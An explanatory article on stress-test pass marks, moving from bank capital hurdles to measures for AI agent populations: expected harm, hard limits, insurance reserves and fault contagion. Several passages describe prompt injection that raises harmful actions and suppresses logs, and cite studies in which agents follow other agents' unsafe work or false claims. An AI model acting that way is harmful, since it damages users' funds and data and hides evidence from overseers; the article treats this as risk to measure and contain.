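# Outcome metrics and pass marks for stress tests of AI agent populations

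## How a capital hurdle works in a bank stress test

A stress test is a simulation or exercise that applies a severe but plausible shock to a system and records what happens. In banking, the source of the best-known examples, a supervisor writes a scenario, which is a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other conditions. The supervisor then estimates what each bank would lose if the economy followed that path, and compares the bank's remaining loss-absorbing funds with a minimum. A scenario is not a forecast, and in the US Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), which gives the results of its crisis-era test, officials thought it virtually certain that the economy would not exactly follow either of their two scenarios.

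The same idea can apply to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for someone, such as trading, purchasing, writing code or answering customers. An agent population is a large number of these agents, often controlled by different firms, that share models, tools or markets and affect one another. A tester could cut off a model that thousands of agents depend on, or feed them a false price, and observe the consequences. A bank test can produce a number that falls above or below a pass mark, but tests of agent populations have no agreed measure or pass mark, so their results are harder to interpret. Bank tests show what such a measure would have to do.

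### The arithmetic

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses. Deposits do not count, because the bank owes them to its customers. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and securities count for more. Most current tests use the strictest class of capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits.

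Take a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets and 12 of capital, and suppose that it loses 6 under the scenario:

- Ratio before the shock: 12 ÷ 100 = 12%
- Ratio after the shock: (12 − 6) ÷ 100 = 6%
- Minimum: 4.5%

The minimum is the hurdle here, the value that the result must stay above (or, for other measures, below) to pass the test. This bank clears it by 1.5 percentage points. A loss of 7.5 points would have brought the bank down to the hurdle. A loss of 8 points would have left it at 4%, and the supervisor could then have told it that it needed 0.5 points of new capital. The 4.5% figure is real, and the Federal Reserve (2026) lists it as the CET1 minimum in its latest results for large US banks.

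In actual tests, banks keep earning income during the recession, which absorbs some of the scenario's losses before they reduce capital. The ratio's denominator, risk-weighted assets, can also change. If the recession made the example bank's loans riskier and raised its risk-weighted assets to 110, its final ratio would be about 5.5% instead of 6%. Supervisors compare the hurdle with the lowest ratio during the scenario as well as the final one, because a bank can fail partway through a recession.

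The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) gives the calculation for seven large UK lenders. The lenders started with a combined CET1 ratio of 14.5%. Income net of expenses added 3.3 percentage points in the first year of the scenario, and losses subtracted 5.6. Higher risk-weighted assets, tax, dividends and similar items subtracted another 1.9. Emergency steps such as cutting dividends and bonuses added back 0.8, which left a low point of 11.0% after rounding. The Bank counted only the emergency steps it judged realistic. It also required the lenders to assume they would keep meeting the credit needs of sound households and businesses. Without that condition, the test would reward banks for protecting their ratios by refusing to lend, which deepens a recession.

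### How the hurdle has changed

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, US supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against two capital targets for the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, a broad class that includes some preferred shares, had to exceed 6% of risk-weighted assets, and its common-equity part had to exceed 4%. Ten firms fell short by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, restructured capital and better revenue than the scenario assumed then cut that to $75 billion. All 19 firms had met the legal minimums at the end of 2008, so the shortfalls came from the new targets rather than existing law. But the Federal Reserve said that the extra capital was not a new standard and that firms did not have to maintain it permanently.

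Later US tests used other pass marks. In 2012 the mark was 5% for common equity, and Fox Business' *Quick Look* counted 15 of 19 companies above it. The insurer MetLife, one of the four that did not pass, complained that the standards were too "bank-centric" for its business.

European regulators changed both the hurdle and the definition of capital it applied to. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, in CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), set the hurdle at a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6%, when the legal minimum was 4%, and said that the 6% served only for that exercise. Seven banks fell short, by a combined €3.5 billion. The following year's hurdle was lower, at 5%, but according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011), it applied to core Tier 1, a stricter definition that left out most hybrid instruments (securities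 part way between debt and shares). Eight fairly small banks failed (five Spanish, two Greek and one Austrian). By 2014 the committee's successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), was using a CET1 ratio of 5.5%, and the EBA (2014) found that 24 banks fell short by a combined €24.6 billion.

The EBA (2016) dropped the pass mark. It published results for 51 banks and passed them to supervisors, who used them to set "Pillar 2 Guidance", the capital that they expect a particular bank to hold above its legal requirements. This guidance is softer than a minimum because it does not count toward the trigger for automatic limits on dividends and bonuses (EBA, 2016). The EBA (2025) kept this approach for its latest test, in which 64 banks lost €547 billion and ended with an average capital ratio of 12%.

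| Test | Hurdle in the adverse scenario | Firms that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| US 2009 | 6% Tier 1 and 4% Tier 1 common | 10 of 19 |
| EU 2010 | 6% Tier 1 | 7 of 91 |
| EU 2011 | 5% core Tier 1 | 8 |
| US 2012 | 5% Tier 1 common | 4 of 19 |
| EU 2014 | 5.5% CET1 | 24 of 123 |
| EU 2016 and 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| UK 2025 | Each bank's own CET1 minimum, 6.2% in aggregate | 0 of 7 |
| US 2026 | 4.5% CET1 | 0 of 32 |

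How strict each hurdle in the table is depends on the percentage, what counted as capital at the time, and how harsh the scenario was. A 5% hurdle after a deep recession can be harder to clear than a 6% hurdle after a mild one.

### Present practice

The European test no longer has a pass mark, but in the euro area the largest fall in a bank's CET1 ratio under the test still determines its level of capital guidance, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient under adverse stress test scenario* (2025). The US has a similar but binding measure, the stress capital buffer. Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026) describes it as an extra capital requirement that grows with a bank's projected losses. The buffer is at least 2.5%, according to S&P Global (2026).

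Setting a requirement by the size of the fall is closer to a pass mark than it looks. In simplified form, the old comparison is

starting ratio − fall ≥ minimum,

which rearranges to

starting ratio ≥ minimum + fall.

The example bank's capital ratio fell by 6 points, so it needs 4.5 + 6 = 10.5% before any shock, and it has 12%. The arithmetic is the same as for a pass mark, but the bank must hold a buffer all year, whereas a pass mark applies on the day of the test. Real buffers differ from this simple sum, partly because they have a 2.5% floor.

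In the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress scenario, unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell 30%, commercial property prices fell 39% and share prices fell 58%. The 32 banks' projected losses were nearly $708 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio dropped from 12.8% to 11.2%. These results did not change how much capital any bank must hold, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to freeze existing buffers until 2027 while the public commented on its models. On September 30 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes it had proposed in 2025. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1. The Federal Reserve will now seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years.

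The averaging starts in 2028, 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects it and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The one dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the test and, with it, the banks' resilience. Industry groups had sued in December 2024 for more say in the process. Their complaint has some merit, since a bank cannot plan for a requirement that jumps for reasons it cannot see. But banks can prepare narrowly for a test they can predict in detail, and this dispute will recur as long as the results affect how much capital they must hold.

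The UK still uses a hurdle but now runs its main test every other year. In 2025 the Bank of England compared each lender's lowest capital ratio only with its legal minimum, while it worked out how accounting rules that bring losses forward should affect the benchmark. Barclays came closest to its minimum, with a low of 9.3% against 7.2%. In future tests the Bank expects to return to a higher hurdle that includes the buffers for systemically important banks. That would have raised the combined hurdle in 2025 from 6.2% to 7.8%, and all seven lenders would still have passed. The lenders also had to clear a second hurdle, a leverage ratio of 3.3%. This ratio ignores most differences in how risky assets are, so it catches a bank whose risk weights understate its risk.

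### Five jobs that the ratio does

Supervisors kept using the capital ratio through all these changes in number and definition. It puts all losses in one unit, and outsiders can observe it when no test is running. It belongs to an identifiable firm. It measures the capital that absorbs losses, and a known action can raise it. Any measure that might replace it in a test of agents should be judged on these five properties.

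A bank stress test can give a single verdict because it measures different losses in the same unit, capital. In the UK test, bad loans lower the capital ratio by 3.3 percentage points, trading losses by 2.0, misconduct by 0.3 and operational failures by 0.1. A defaulted mortgage and a compensation bill for mis-selling have little else in common, but both reduce capital, so the test can count them together. Even for banks, capital is an incomplete measure, because a solvent bank can still run out of cash. The 2010 CEBS exercise did not directly test for that. MetLife complained that a ratio built around loans may describe an insurer badly.

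Banks report their capital routinely, so the tester cannot invent the starting point. The Federal Reserve (2026) plots the participating banks' combined capital ratio back to 2009 in its background notes to the 2026 test, using a standard regulatory filing. Anyone can check whether a bank that did well in June still has its capital in December, which would be impossible for a quantity that exists only inside a simulation.

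In 2009, US supervisors assigned each capital shortfall to a named company, which had 30 days to design a plan to cover it and six months to carry out the plan. If they had published only the $185 billion total, no particular company would have been responsible for raising the money.

The same test shows how much the result depends on measuring the capital that actually absorbs losses. The 19 firms had virtually no shortfall in Tier 1 capital, the broad measure. Nearly the whole shortfall was in common equity, which takes losses before any other layer of capital. Ten firms had plenty of capital in total but too little common equity. A supervisor who looked only at Tier 1 would have passed almost all of them.

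A bank can sell shares, keep its profits, cut its dividend or sell assets, and each of these has a predictable effect on its capital ratio. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten firms had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion by November 2009. A hurdle can also prompt banks to act before the results are out. European banks raised €53.6 billion of equity between January and September 2014, before the EBA published that year's results. These cases show that managers knew how to respond to a low ratio, but they don't prove that the banks were safe. Some banks have passed a test and failed soon afterwards.

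### Outcome metrics and exposure indicators

A bank's lowest capital ratio in a scenario is an outcome metric, which the tester measures after the shock. An exposure indicator describes how vulnerable a bank or a system looks beforehand. For example, the share of a bank's lending that goes to commercial property is an exposure indicator, while the bank's loss when property prices fall by 39% is an outcome.

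Losses are seldom proportional to exposure, so exposure is a poor substitute for them even though it is easier to measure. Most UK mortgages are for less than 70% of the home's value, so after a moderate fall in prices most homes are still worth more than the loans against them. Beyond a fall of about 30%, more and more loans exceed the value of the homes. The Bank of England estimated that a further 10 percentage points on the fall in house prices would roughly double mortgage losses, although the banks' exposure would be the same.

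For an agent population, the number of firms that rely on one AI model is an exposure indicator. The money or hours of work those firms lose when the model fails are outcomes. Suppose two groups of a hundred firms all use the same model, but only the firms in the first group have a tested substitute. The indicator is the same for both groups, yet within an hour of an outage the second group would have greater losses. Exposure indicators are still useful for deciding which shocks to simulate, but a hurdle should be set on an outcome.

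### Pass marks for agent populations

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a pass mark for an agent population. The Bank of England has come closest. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, which follows a shock across banks, funds and other firms together. Officials worry that trading agents could amplify market stress by responding to it in similar ways. But the people who described the discussions also said that the Bank had decided nothing and had other candidates. Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but it treats AI as a source of losses for investors and lenders and does not test the agents.

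## Why AI agents have no equivalent of capital

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but they write in their own names and describe the paper as preliminary.

The argument starts from how banks manage the risk of relying on a model. A credit model produces an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and a loan officer can question it before any money moves. An agent may approve the loan and send the money itself, so its mistakes are actions. The harm they do depends on how far their effects spread and whether anyone can undo them.

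### Three conditions for capital

Capital can cover all of a bank's losses because each is measured in money. A single session with a customer-service agent could send $5,000 to the wrong account, leak 200 customer records and break a rule on financial advice. To add up these harms, a tester has to decide how many dollars a leaked record is worth. Nagaraj and Lee object that any such conversion rate is a value judgement presented as a technical constant.

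Capital also offsets losses one for one, whatever caused them. If ρ(X) is the extra capital that a bank in financial position X needs, then adding m dollars reduces the need by exactly m:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.

The safeguards around agents, such as human review, limited permissions, rollback tools and kill switches, do not work like capital. Reviewers can stop a bad payment before it leaves, but no number of reviewers can undo it afterwards. A dollar of capital also absorbs a dollar of loss however much capital a firm already holds, whereas each added unit of a safeguard reduces losses by less than the one before. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this by varying the amount of human review and recording the loss that only 1% of sessions exceeded. Extra review lowered that loss by $4,056 per unit when there was almost no review, and by $589 per unit when review was near saturation.

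The remaining condition is that money can later make good the loss. A bank that writes off a loan can rebuild its capital from profits or new shares, but no reserve can make a leaked database private again. Nagaraj and Lee also give the example of an irrevocable payment, which is weaker. If an agent wrongly sends away $80,000 of a customer's money, the firm can repay the customer from its own funds even if it never recovers the transfer, just as a bank absorbs a bad loan. Payment can repair the harm from many irreversible actions. Where it cannot, a money buffer fails, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works, assuming that reviewers cannot stop the action first.

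### Expected harm, step by step

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt that they would lose, and the amount owed at the time. A $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of $800. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

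The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes before a person checks its work. Let h be the chance that any one step is harmful. The chance that a step is harmless is 1 − h, and the chance that all of T steps are harmless is (1 − h)^T, if each step carries the same independent risk. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h = 0.4%, the probability is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles a small risk, not more than doubles it as they write, and the curve flattens as the probability nears 100%. They are still right that an agent that works for longer without a check is more likely to do something harmful.

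Severity is the damage that remains after recovery. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting a harmful action in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the damage. If a firm detects 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair the damage from 94% of those, it recovers about 85% of the damage and bears the other 15%. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems that the action can affect. It should include those accessible through permissions that the agent holds but seldom uses, because an attacker may use them.

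Suppose a harmful action does $1,000 of damage to each account it reaches and normally reaches one account. The expected harm per session is 4.7% × $150 × 1, or about $7.

### Why the factors rise together in an attack

The $7 figure applies to a normal session. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). A single attack can make harmful steps more likely, suppress the logs that would reveal them, and give the agent access to more accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises the chance of a financially harmful step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share from 85% to 25%, and multiplies reach by 2.5. The table below applies those values to the $1,000 example and assumes, as the simulation does, that attackers hit 3% of sessions.

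| | Normal session | Session under attack | Average over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful action | 4.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| Damage left after recovery, per account | $150 | $750 | $168 |
| Accounts reached | 1 | 2.5 | 1.045 |
| Expected harm | $7 | $1,702 | $58 |

A tester who averaged each factor separately and multiplied the averages would get 7.3% × $168 × 1.045, or about $13. The correct average is $58, which is higher because the high values occur in the same sessions. Even this is too low for sessions under attack, since the formula counts a session with several harmful actions as if it had one. At 18% per step, 12 steps would contain about two harmful actions on average.

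The full simulation covers 500,000 sessions of a customer-operations agent, each with 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. The expected financial loss per session is $838 if the factors are treated as independent and $1,775 if they move together. One session in a thousand loses more than $373,084, which is 210 times the $1,775 expected loss. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

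Nagaraj and Lee chose plausible parameter values rather than estimating them from real deployments, so none of the dollar figures can serve as a benchmark. They also built the simulation so that an attack worsens every factor at once. It can therefore show how much this assumption matters, but not whether real attacks behave this way. Better data will be hard to get. A bank can estimate default rates from decades of loans, but attackers change their methods once defenders learn to stop them, so past attack frequencies don't reliably predict future ones. A stress test can avoid part of the problem by running the whole attack and measuring the resulting loss directly, instead of measuring each factor in a separate trial and multiplying.

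### Limits that must all hold

In place of a ratio, Nagaraj and Lee use a list of limits, and an agent system is acceptable only if it meets every one. Their simulation has four:

- a financial loss of no more than $2,500
- a score of no more than 6 on an index of data exposure
- a score of no more than 6 on an index of compliance breaches
- an irreversible catastrophe, here a large external transfer, in no more than 1 session in 1,000.

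The limits on money, data and compliance apply to the worst sessions, not the average one, and a firm can trade them against each other when setting them. Its risk committee might accept more data exposure in return for a lower limit on financial losses, if it states the terms openly. The limit on catastrophes is hard, so good performance on other measures cannot offset a breach. Nagaraj and Lee would give each tradable limit to the department that manages that risk, such as finance or data security, and leave the hard limit to the board, the legal department or a regulator.

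In the simulation, a limit was hard in practice when more of one safeguard could not make up for too little of the other. Nagaraj and Lee tried many combinations of human review and the ability to reverse actions, and 53% met all four limits. Below a certain level of review, every combination failed. More ability to reverse actions did not help, because it has no effect on a transfer that nobody can reverse. With an attacker 1.5 times as strong, the share of combinations that met all four limits fell to 38%.

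In the UK's bank stress test, a lender must clear both a capital hurdle and a leverage hurdle. Both are ratios of capital, so issuing new shares helps the lender clear both, but a firm that runs AI agents may need a different remedy for each hurdle it fails to clear.

### How a weighted score can hide a breach

An alternative is to combine the results into one weighted score, which would restore the single number that makes bank tests easy to read. Suppose that a tester sets three limits for a population of purchasing agents under stress: losses of at most $1 million, at most 1,000 leaked customer records and, as a hard limit, no irrevocable transfers without authority. A second tester instead adds together the financial loss, $100 for each leaked record and $200,000 for each unauthorized irrevocable transfer, and passes a population if the total is $1 million or less.

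| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | $900,000 | $200,000 |
| Leaked records | 800 | 300 |
| Irrevocable transfers without authority | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted score | $980,000 | $830,000 |
| Result by score | Pass | Pass |
| Result by limits | Pass | Fail |

Population B breaches the hard limit three times but still passes and ranks above A, because its low financial losses offset the charges for the transfers. Increasing the charge to $300,000 per transfer would raise B's score to $1.13 million, so B would fail. But a population with the same losses and two transfers would still pass, at $830,000.

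A single score can contain a hard limit, although Nagaraj and Lee argue that any such score lets good results elsewhere make up for breaking one. If the charge for one transfer is more than $1 million, a single transfer fails the population whatever else happens. But the limit no longer holds if the score weights the charge by the probability of a transfer. A 10% chance of a $2 million charge then adds only $200,000, and a population with low losses can still pass. A tester who wants a hard limit should therefore state it separately.

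Scores have an advantage over lists of limits. Under the limits above, a population fails if it leaks 1,001 records, even if it does well on everything else, while one that barely meets every limit passes. With a score, the extra record makes only a small difference, which is probably right. Scores may be most useful for comparing populations that have already met the hard limits.

A hard limit can also permit many catastrophes if it is set as a rate. A limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions permits 1,000 catastrophes a year if the agents run a million sessions. In the simulation, review alone could reduce the rate to about 0.66 per 1,000, which meets the limit but would still mean about 660 irreversible transfers a year at that volume. Nagaraj and Lee would instead make the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send irrevocable payments. A tester can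 check such a rule by trying to make the agents break it. If a limit has to be a rate, the tester should tell whoever approves it how many events a year it would permit at the firm's expected volume.

### Buffers made of safeguards

Not everyone has given up on a bank-style buffer. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes one for the systems that AI companies use internally, made of safeguards instead of money. A riskier system would need stronger network isolation, tighter restrictions on tools, slower deployment and more audits. The size of the buffer would depend partly on a quantity that Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk:

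training compute × autonomy × reach,

with autonomy and reach each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. The buffer would also grow if experts had spent few hours attacking the system in tests, or if its safe behavior proved inconsistent under attack.

Mehta's proposal usefully follows bank rules in raising requirements as risk rises. But compute, autonomy and reach indicate exposure, and hours of testing measure effort. Only the consistency of safe behavior comes close to an outcome metric. The safeguards are also not interchangeable, since an extra audit does not isolate a network. Mehta acknowledges that no accounting identity lets an auditor verify "AI capital", that no market continuously reprices an AI company's risk, and that no lender of last resort exists if the buffer fails. He also accepts that critics could see the ratios as false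 assurance, and answers that exercises should calibrate and test the ratios before anyone relies on them.

### Where money still works

Many of the losses that agents cause are financial, and for those a money buffer can do much of what capital does for a bank. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that handle a user's funds. In its example, a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. A third party holds the agent's $2 fee until someone has checked the result. An underwriter charges the user 20 cents to take on the risk and requires the agent's provider to deposit $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way that the policy covers, the underwriter repays the user's loss up to an agreed maximum. The design covers only monetary assets. Hua and colleagues say that extending it to other assets is straightforward but highly dependent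 on context, and that context includes the exchange rates that Nagaraj and Lee object to.

Other designs come closer to a capital reserve. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a provider makes specific promises about its agent's behavior and deposits funds that pay users a fixed sum for each proven violation. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), software prices each action before the agent takes it, and the agent may proceed only if the remaining reserve covers that price. Otherwise the software substitutes a safer action or escalates the decision.

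A stress test could compare reserves like these with the claims that a shock produces, much as a bank test compares capital with losses. Suppose a provider deposits 1 unit of the cryptocurrency ether and promises 0.05 for each violation. The deposit covers 20 claims, which may be plenty in normal times. If one faulty update caused 500 proven violations in an hour, the provider would owe 25 ether, and the deposit would cover 4% of that. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* sets a minimum deposit that covers only one payout. A provider can therefore follow the rules and still be unable to pay all its claims after a common fault, which is a failure that hits many agents at once because they share a model, provider, tool or data source.

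Commercial insurance provides a financial buffer against some harms that have no market price. The reinsurer Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Insurers can thus put a dollar figure on a data breach, which weakens the claim that different harms have no common unit. However, that figure measures the cost of compensating people and repairing systems, and a regulator need not permit data leaks just because someone can pay that cost.

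BNN Bloomberg reports that several companies, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for AI-specific losses such as false outputs. Others are rewriting cyber policies that leave it unclear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. Meanwhile, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers that appear to be preparing to exclude AI risk.

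Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect that insurers can offer AI agent policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and standards. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market, but the report also describes the obstacles. Most of the risk now falls under older policies that don't mention it and weren't priced for it. Agents also change so quickly that models based on past claims will lag behind them.

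For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that arise when an upstream AI model provider fails, because too many customers could claim at once. A firm may therefore be well insured against its own agent's mistakes but not against the outage that a population stress test would simulate. For the most extreme losses, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, they look beyond ordinary insurance to catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer through which AI developers would pool their risks, and government backstops.

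## How far a failure spreads

A purchasing agent that misreads a price may cost its owner a few thousand dollars. If it passes the wrong price to other agents and they act on it, the total loss depends mostly on how many agents the error reaches. Containment means keeping a failure from spreading beyond the agents where it began, and testers can measure it in several ways.

### Four measures of containment

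Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents run by 20 firms, and a tester plants a false supplier record in one agent. That agent passes the record to three others, one of those passes it to two more, and the spread stops.

- Share of agents affected: 6 of 1,000, or 0.6%
- Firms reached: 3, if the six agents belong to three firms
- Depth: 2 steps from the first agent to the last
- Branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each affected agent goes on to affect: 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83

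The share is easy to understand but easy to manipulate, since an operator can halve it by adding 1,000 idle agents. The number of firms matters because each new firm brings another set of managers, contracts and customers into the response. Depth is the number of hand-offs the fault survived. It is a poor measure of damage, because a bad file that 500 agents read directly has a depth of 1.

The branching ratio is the most useful of the four for prediction, because it indicates whether the fault would keep spreading in a larger population. But a tester can't get it from one outbreak and has to pool many runs. If an outbreak starts in one agent and ends after affecting n, the other n − 1 agents all caught the fault from another agent, so the average number of agents each affected agent passed it to is always (n − 1)/n. Even an outbreak that hit all 1,000 agents would give 0.999.

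### From branching ratio to outbreak size

Call the branching ratio b. The first agent affects b others on average, each of those affects b more, and so on, so the expected total T, counting the first agent, is

T = 1 + b + b² + b³ + …

Multiplying both sides by b gives the same series without its first term, so bT = T − 1. When b is below 1, this rearranges to

T = 1/(1 − b).

A ratio of 0.5 gives an average outbreak of 2 agents, 0.8 gives 5 and 0.95 gives 20. The table also shows how often an outbreak would be much larger than average, assuming that the population is very large and the number of agents each one affects follows a Poisson distribution with mean b.

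| Branching ratio | Average agents affected | Outbreaks that stop at the first agent | Outbreaks of more than 20 agents | Outbreaks of more than 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0.06% | Almost none |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 14% | 4% |

At a ratio of 0.8, few outbreaks are close to the average size of 5 agents. Nearly half never spread beyond the first agent, and one in 20 affects more than 20. A tester who reports the mean of ten trials could easily have seen none of the large outbreaks.

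A hurdle of 1, or just under it, would be a poor choice because small errors in the estimated ratio have a much larger effect in the formula near 1. Suppose the tester's estimate is too low by 0.03. If the estimate is 0.5, the tester would calculate an average outbreak of 2 agents when the true average is 2.1. If the estimate is 0.95, the tester would calculate 20 agents when the true average is 50. The ratio may also be higher in a crisis than on the day of the test. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents may defer to each other more under stress, though they say no experiment has tested this yet.

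Above 1, the sum has no finite value, and the size of the population sets the limit. Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result from the mathematics of epidemics. They assume that links between agents are random and that each link transmits the fault independently. The share S of the population that a large outbreak reaches then satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−bS).

The term e^(−bS) is the chance that an agent escapes because none of its links to affected agents carries the fault. The outbreak reaches a share S of the population, which is 31% when the ratio b is 1.2, 64% when it is 1.6 and 80% when it is 2.

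In the same model, S is also the chance that a fault in one randomly chosen agent starts a large outbreak. At a ratio of 1.2, about 69% of faults die out by themselves, so five trials on such a population would produce no large outbreak about 15% of the time.

The jump at 1 is sharp only in very large populations, so a smaller population below that threshold can still have occasional outbreaks. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated faults among 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the false claim. At a ratio of 0.64, 4.6% of the 500 runs became outbreaks, compared with 19.6% at a ratio of 1.20.

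### Contacts and adoption

The ratio has two parts:

branching ratio = contacts per affected agent × chance that a contact adopts the fault.

If an agent sends work containing an error to four others, and each has a 20% chance of acting on the error, an average of 0.8 agents will act on it, so the ratio is 0.8. The ratio includes only contacts made before someone stops the first agent, so a faster response lowers it.

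Multiplying the average number of contacts by the average chance of adoption is safe only when agents have similar numbers of contacts. Suppose 90 agents have 2 contacts each, 10 coordinating agents have 22 each, and faults can travel both ways along a link. The average is 4 contacts, so a 20% chance of adoption gives a ratio of 0.8. But a spreading fault tends to reach the well-connected agents, because 55% of all links lead to them. Excluding the link the fault arrived by, an agent it reaches has 12 contacts on average, which gives a ratio of 2.4. A tester who used the simple average would pass a population in which one fault could reach a large share of the agents.

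A tester can also miss a whole route by which a fault spreads. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish faults that spread through shared credentials and tools from those that spread by persuasion, when one agent's message convinces another to take a harmful action with its own legitimate permissions. If the technical route has a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, even though each route alone is below 1. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can only repeat the message, the overall ratio is the larger of the two, 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

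Their preferred remedy is to divide the population into isolated groups. At a ratio of 2, eight equal groups limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 10% of all agents, instead of 80%. This limit fails if an attacker starts in several groups at once. It also fails if the operator separates the groups' tools but still lets agents message other groups, and the ratio for persuasion alone is above 1.

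How likely an agent is to adopt a fault is harder to observe than how many contacts it has. Its behavior on ordinary tasks is a poor guide, because an agent that almost never starts a harmful plan may still continue one that another agent started. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested four AI models as agents. The agents took a harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks after exposure to another agent's unsafe work.

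The gap is large, but the study ran only 20 scenarios, once each. A rate of 5% is therefore a single scenario, and a model with no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks could have a true rate as high as 14%. The test material may also influence an agent more than an ordinary message from another agent would. Wu and colleagues measured whether an exposed agent acted, not whether it passed the fault on, so they warn against inferring a branching ratio from their figures. Estimating that ratio would require measurements in a working group of agents.

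### An experiment that varied the contacts

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with real models, in which they connected six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 and gave them 36 made-up questions, each with two possible answers. In each trial, one agent began with a false answer and reported it to its contacts. Every other agent had a private source that pointed to the right answer. An agent decided only once whether to accept the false answer, when it first received it, and passed the answer on only if it had accepted it.

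The experiment used the same questions with two, four and five contacts per agent. For all 36 questions, the researchers counted how many of the first agent's contacts accepted its false answer. For 12 of the questions, they also tracked the false answer until it stopped spreading.

| Contacts per agent | Agents directly affected by the first agent | Share of exposed contacts that adopted | Share of the other five agents ever affected | Average depth |
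|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |

Adoption stayed at exactly one third, so the direct spread rose in proportion to the number of contacts. This matches the formula, but adoption was constant because of the experiment's design. The private sources were labelled 74%, 78%, 80%, 82%, 86% and 90% reliable, and the false report was always labelled 80% reliable. The agents followed these labels in all 420 decisions. Agents whose source was rated below 80% accepted the false answer, those with a source rated 80% said they were unsure, and those with a higher-rated source kept the right answer. Niu and colleagues present the result as a test of the mechanism under controlled conditions, not an estimate of how easily agents mislead each other in ordinary work. Without such labels, agents might become more willing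 to accept a claim as more of their contacts repeat it, and adoption would then rise with the number of contacts.

The experiment also shows how a small population can distort the measures. Two of the networks had first-step ratios above 1, but the false answer never reached more than a third of the other agents on average, because at most two of the six had sources weak enough for them to accept it. With five contacts, the first agent exposed everyone at once and no further step was possible, so the average depth fell back to 1.00 while the reach stayed the same. The same first-step ratio could lead to a very different outcome in a population of thousands.

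### Faults that grow and faults that shrink

Many companies arrange agents in a line, where each one works on the output of the one before. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested a line of four: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Wang planted faults such as false facts and unwanted preferences, and a separate model judged whether the output reflected them. Across 100 runs without defenses, contamination rose by a factor of 1.9, from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last.

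When agents work in a line, each hands its work to only one other, so hand-offs alone can't produce a branching ratio above 1. If both percentages are shares of the same runs, at least 35% of runs ended contaminated after a first stage that the judge marked as clean. Either the judge missed some early contamination, or the fault reached later agents another way, such as through shared tools. A tester who followed only the visible errors from one agent to the next would have undercounted the spread.

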